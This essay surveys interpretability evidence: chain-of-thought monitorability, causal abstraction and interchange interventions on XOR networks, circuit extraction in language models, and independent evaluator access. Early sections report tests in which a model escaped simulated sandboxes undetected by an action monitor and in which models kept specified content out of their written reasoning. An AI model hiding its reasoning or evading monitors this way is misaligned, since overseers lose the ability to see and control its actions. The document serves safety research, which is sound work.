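Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards. The model writes the steps before the answer and they become part of its input, so the answer can depend on them. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, the text must be part of the computation. A tester can check whether the answer depends on a particular step by editing that step and letting the model continue. If the answer changes reliably, it depended on the step. If it doesn't change, the model may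 have reached the answer some other way or corrected the edit.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They called this promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who did the work, added in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

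A behavioural test can rule out some claims about a model's mechanism, such as the claim that it must write out its steps to solve hard problems. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技 reports a figure of about 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most about six minutes for the earlier models tested. GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't have to write out its steps for problems of this difficulty, although the result doesn't show what the network does instead.

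It also changes what a tester can infer from reasoning that looks harmless. If a task is well beyond what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of seeing at least part of the work. As the limit rises from six minutes to 40, more tasks fall below it, and for those tasks, finding no suspicious steps in the written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model took none.

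Models can also control what they write. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where these two abilities come from. Better text prediction from pretraining and certain changes in architecture can both help a model solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning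 to become harder as models improve.

A monitor can ignore a model's reasoning and watch only its actions. AISI tested this by having models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

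## What access to a model's internals adds

White-box access lets researchers observe a network's hidden units and intervene on them. The units are then no longer latent variables, so the reduction to a single arrow from prompt to output no longer applies. The theorem on probing observed variables implies that interventions can distinguish any two wirings of the same units.

The earlier section described two ReLU networks for XOR. The difference network has the units ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A), and adds them. The sum network has the units ReLU(A + B) and ReLU(A + B − 1), and subtracts twice the second from the first.

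| A | B | Units of the difference network | Units of the sum network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for every pair of bits, but anyone who sets A and B to 1 and reads the hidden units can tell the networks apart.

Setting a unit's value can reveal things that reading it can't. One unit's value often determines another's, and an observer who only reads them can't tell which of the two the output depends on. An experimenter can test this by changing one while holding the other constant.

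### One interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose the hypothesis is that the difference network follows the two-case procedure and that its first unit holds "A without B".

1. Run the network on a base input, A = 0 and B = 0. Both units are 0 and the output is 0.
2. Run it on a source input, A = 1 and B = 0. The first unit is 1.
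3. Run the base input again, but set the first unit to the 1 from the source run. The second unit is still 0, so the output is 1 + 0 = 1.
4. Make the same change in the hypothesised procedure. "A without B" is now 1 and "B without A" is 0, so the procedure returns 1, which matches the network.

If the first unit had no influence, the output would have stayed at 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network and the hypothesis agree.

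Some pairs put the network in a state that no input produces. For example, when the base is A = 0, B = 1 and the source is A = 1, B = 0, both units are 1 after the copy. The network then returns 2, while the procedure returns 1. The two agree only if we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, in which case all 16 pairs match.

This network can't follow the not-both procedure. The procedure uses "A or B", which is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1, but both hidden units are 0 in either case, so "A or B" can't be recovered from them. Similarly, the sum network can't follow the two-case procedure, because its units have the same values for A = 1, B = 0 as for A = 0, B = 1.

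### Circuits and causal abstraction

Anyone with the weights already knows how a network's units are connected. They usually want a simpler description that is still correct, which has to specify what happens in the network and where.

Researchers answer the first question by finding a circuit, which is a part of the network's graph that contains at least one path from input to output and reproduces the behaviour of interest when the rest is switched off. In language models, the nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge means that one component's output is part of another's input. Researchers switch off an edge by replacing its signal with zero, an average, or the signal from a different prompt.

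Causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's states and preserves the effects of interventions. This means that changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Interchange interventions test this condition on a sample of changes.

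*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions alone doesn't establish where each variable of the algorithm is in the network. To locate the variables, the map has to be constructive, which means it assigns each variable its own, non-overlapping block of units. But a variable may involve many units, each of which also does other things. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations first, for example by rotating them, and assign variables to the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains this transformation to make the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's predictions. Because the method searches for the map that gives the hypothesis the best score, a good score is partly a result of the search.

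### Counting the explanations of one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can meet these standards. They trained a network on XOR and followed both strategies that researchers use. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Of the network's circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each one, the search listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that was consistent from layer to layer. It found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit, counting readings that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as the same.

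The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. With just two candidate algorithms, the search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, not counting those that another mapping already covered. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so by this measure the network implemented each of them in many places. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a given network can be aligned with a given high-level model in more than one way.

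The sum network shows how one unit can have more than one reading. Its first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 gives the reading "A or B", and a threshold between 1 and 2 gives "A and B". Only "A or B" works in that network, because the other unit also represents "A and B" and the output needs more than that. With more units, several readings can fit together.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. The search also undercounted explanations for the first strategy because it skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

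When Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. There is little evidence on whether realistic tasks leave far fewer candidates, though they might, because XOR has only four inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. In a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers, which had three units each.

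Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and include a reason for anything it leaves out.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

The XOR counts come from a search over simple maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow the map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for the kind of interchange intervention researchers use in practice.

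The lookup-table network for XOR, which has one hidden unit for each of the four inputs, shows how this can happen. It follows the two-case procedure because its output is the sum of one unit for "A without B" and one for "B without A". The other two units have no effect on the output, so the network doesn't follow the not-both procedure if we copy its units as they are. But we can build a map that translates each hidden state into the values of "A or B" and "A and B" for that input, plus leftover numbers that keep the inputs distinct.

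If the base is A = B = 0 and the source is A = B = 1, and we copy the value of "A or B" from the source into the base, the not-both procedure has "A or B" = 1 and "A and B" = 0, so it predicts 1. The map must translate this new combination back into a hidden state, and we can choose one for which the network returns 1. If we choose the same way for every other combination, the network passes every test. The same method works for any other procedure that computes XOR, because the map already contains the procedure's answers.

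Two of the five assumptions require only that the network have a different hidden state for each input and enough hidden states for every possible output. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as prompts can; that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order; and that it solves the task.

The theorem doesn't apply to the difference network because that network gives A = B = 0 and A = B = 1 the same hidden state. The shared hidden state also let us rule out the not-both procedure. Language models seem to lose very little information about their prompts, and Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely lose none, if we ignore rounding. So we mostly can't use the same simple argument to rule out procedures in language models.

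By the theorem, a suitable map exists, and the experiments show that training can often find one. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task. In such a case, the map has learned the task and uses the network only as a store of information about the prompt.

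Findings about where a network represents a variable can also disappear when the maps are more flexible. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs for equality, linear maps found the intermediate variables easily in the first two layers and much less well in the third, as earlier work had reported. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The exception was an algorithm that copied the first input and did everything else in one step, for which every map had an accuracy of around 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

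### Which restrictions help

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the sentence task, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. A measure of the model's mechanism should behave this way. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so these maps may also learn part of the task.

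*Parasite Features* (November 2026) gives a further reason for caution by showing that some linear maps can connect features that have no causal relation in the network and so imitate the variable in the hypothesis. In one test, the more flexible of these maps let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, which are stricter, failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

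A linear map can also miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols use non-linear codes. But according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), as of August 2025 nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is only weak evidence that such representations are rare, because researchers mostly searched with linear tools.

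Another restriction is that the map must work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear maps on sentences with names that had not occurred in training, accuracy was low. A map that merely stores answers should fail in this way, so the test is informative for any form of map. Running the same search on an untrained network is also useful, because if the hypothesis does equally well there, the score is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

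The strictest option is to use the network's own units untransformed. Most researchers thought this unpromising because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Two recent findings cast doubt on that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), researchers at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

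If these results hold for other models, they narrow the choice of map, because researchers would have a reason to try single neurons before rotations and to distrust a hypothesis that needs a complicated map. Explanations still wouldn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates directly to units, without rotation, and found tens of thousands of interpretations for one small network. Researchers who know a neuron's main function also still need to find out which other neurons it works with and whether the output depends on it for a given task.

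### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes arise because researchers draw causal conclusions from a weaker kind of evidence. They distinguish three kinds of question, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
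|---|---|---|
| Can we predict refusal from the activations at this layer? | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The layer influences refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the change works against new attacks |
| Would a particular change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked for this prompt | Whether it would work for others |

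On this view, switching off a circuit supports a claim about the effect of doing so, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has a unique location.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about a reasoning graph, and then whether changing those states affects its answers. Zhong, He and colleagues represented logic problems as graphs in which premises lead to conclusions, and trained simple linear probes to predict each statement's place in the graph from the hidden states. In Qwen3-14B, the probes did best around layer 25, and shuffling the labels removed nearly all of their predictive power. This shows only that the information is present. The researchers then nudged the hidden states of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the correct graph while it was writing. This corrected some wrong answers, so the states do influence what the model answers.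 But the researchers computed the nudge from the correct proof, so it could also have worked by giving the model information about the solution, whether or not the model normally reasons with such a graph.

Joshi and colleagues consider claims of the third kind largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic when the change is fully specified, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. It is harder to test a claim that mentions a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". The experimenter must know which activations represent that recognition, so the test depends on the choice of map.

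It also matters whether someone can vary the concepts separately. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies this problem for latent variables seen only through pairs of observations, one from before an unknown intervention and one from after. Earlier work had shown that such pairs identify the whole latent graph, up to relabelling, if interventions sometimes target each variable alone. The paper shows that when interventions target groups of variables, the data may identify only a coarser graph.

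### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and helps people change it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions.

Interpretability researchers have already debated this. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and co-authors warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and co-authors replied, among other things, that the explanation still predicts and controls the network's behaviour.

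Both can be right, because explanations serve different purposes. Someone who wants to steer a model may not care whether the pathway was dormant, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the model already reasons in a certain way. Even for control, having several valid circuits can be a practical problem. If a developer disables one of two circuits that can each produce a behaviour, the other may still produce it. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a benchmark doesn't by itself show when a method will work elsewhere.

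### Many circuits for one mechanism

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt listed five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target word next.

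They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled words by frequency. For each condition, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. The extraction method removes an edge if replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

The circuits looked specialised. In all five models, two circuits for the same band shared more edges than two circuits for different bands, although the gap was small. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger than circuits for more common words.

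Tests of what the circuits do gave a different picture:

- Edges that appeared for only one band, when added to the edges shared by all, raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.
- In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three extractions for the same band, yet each circuit did about equally well on the data for the others.

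Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method samples from an equivalence class of interchangeable circuits. A control experiment makes this more convincing by showing that the same tests can detect a real difference. The team trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another, and confirmed in six of them that the two rules used different components. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit for the other, and the overlap between circuits was 0.21 across rules, compared with 0.79 within a rule.

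They also copied activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band pairs. These figures come from late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model, where the hidden state may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the bands encode the answer similarly, but it is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism for reaching it.

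The way researchers score a circuit can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Scored this way, the edges common to all five conditions reached accuracies of 51–99%, compared with 12–62% when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges.

A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement gave similar results for transfer, but circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger. Neither experiment rules out differences at a finer level, such as which token positions or which features within a component the model uses.

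### Several mechanisms for one task

The opposite mistake is to assume that one circuit is one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, in one dataset and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. They scored circuits for faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

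| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks because it combines parts of both mechanisms. Of its edges, 98% appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a dataset involves just one mechanism.

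Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task, which gave 136 pairs across three models.

| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
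| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous, since one mechanism could contain the other or the two could partly overlap. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

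Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which edges matter for each one before extracting circuits. For the seven clearest pairs, this mostly put the two variants in different groups without using their labels. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the examples were grouped at random. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

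The two studies are compatible because one changed only word frequency, while the other changed the wording and structure of the problems. A model may well copy rare and common words the same way but handle the first and eighth items of a list differently. The studies also set different thresholds. Rai and colleagues count any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure to transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for edges on their own band, but discounted it because it disappeared when they switched edges off in other ways.

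Both studies show that comparing edges is a poor way to count mechanisms. The pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45, which is higher than the 0.37 between interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model. The models and extraction methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but we can't infer separate mechanisms from low overlap or a shared mechanism from higher overlap. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs is much more informative.

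### What outside evaluators may see

The language models in these experiments are all open, so anybody can repeat the interventions. Outsiders studying commercial models depend on the access the developer allows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

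OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access to staff, documents and training records can show evaluators much about how a company built and tested a model. To test a claim about mechanism, they also need to read and change the model's activations, and preferably to run the same analysis on an untrained copy or an early checkpoint. An agreement that covers only outputs and documents would leave the same ambiguities as black-box testing. Redactions could also prevent readers from judging a claim about a circuit, because they need to know which components it includes and how the evaluators switched off the rest.

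Even full access is only as useful as the methods for analysing a model's internals. In the audits of models with planted behaviours, white-box tools sometimes made the auditor less successful. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
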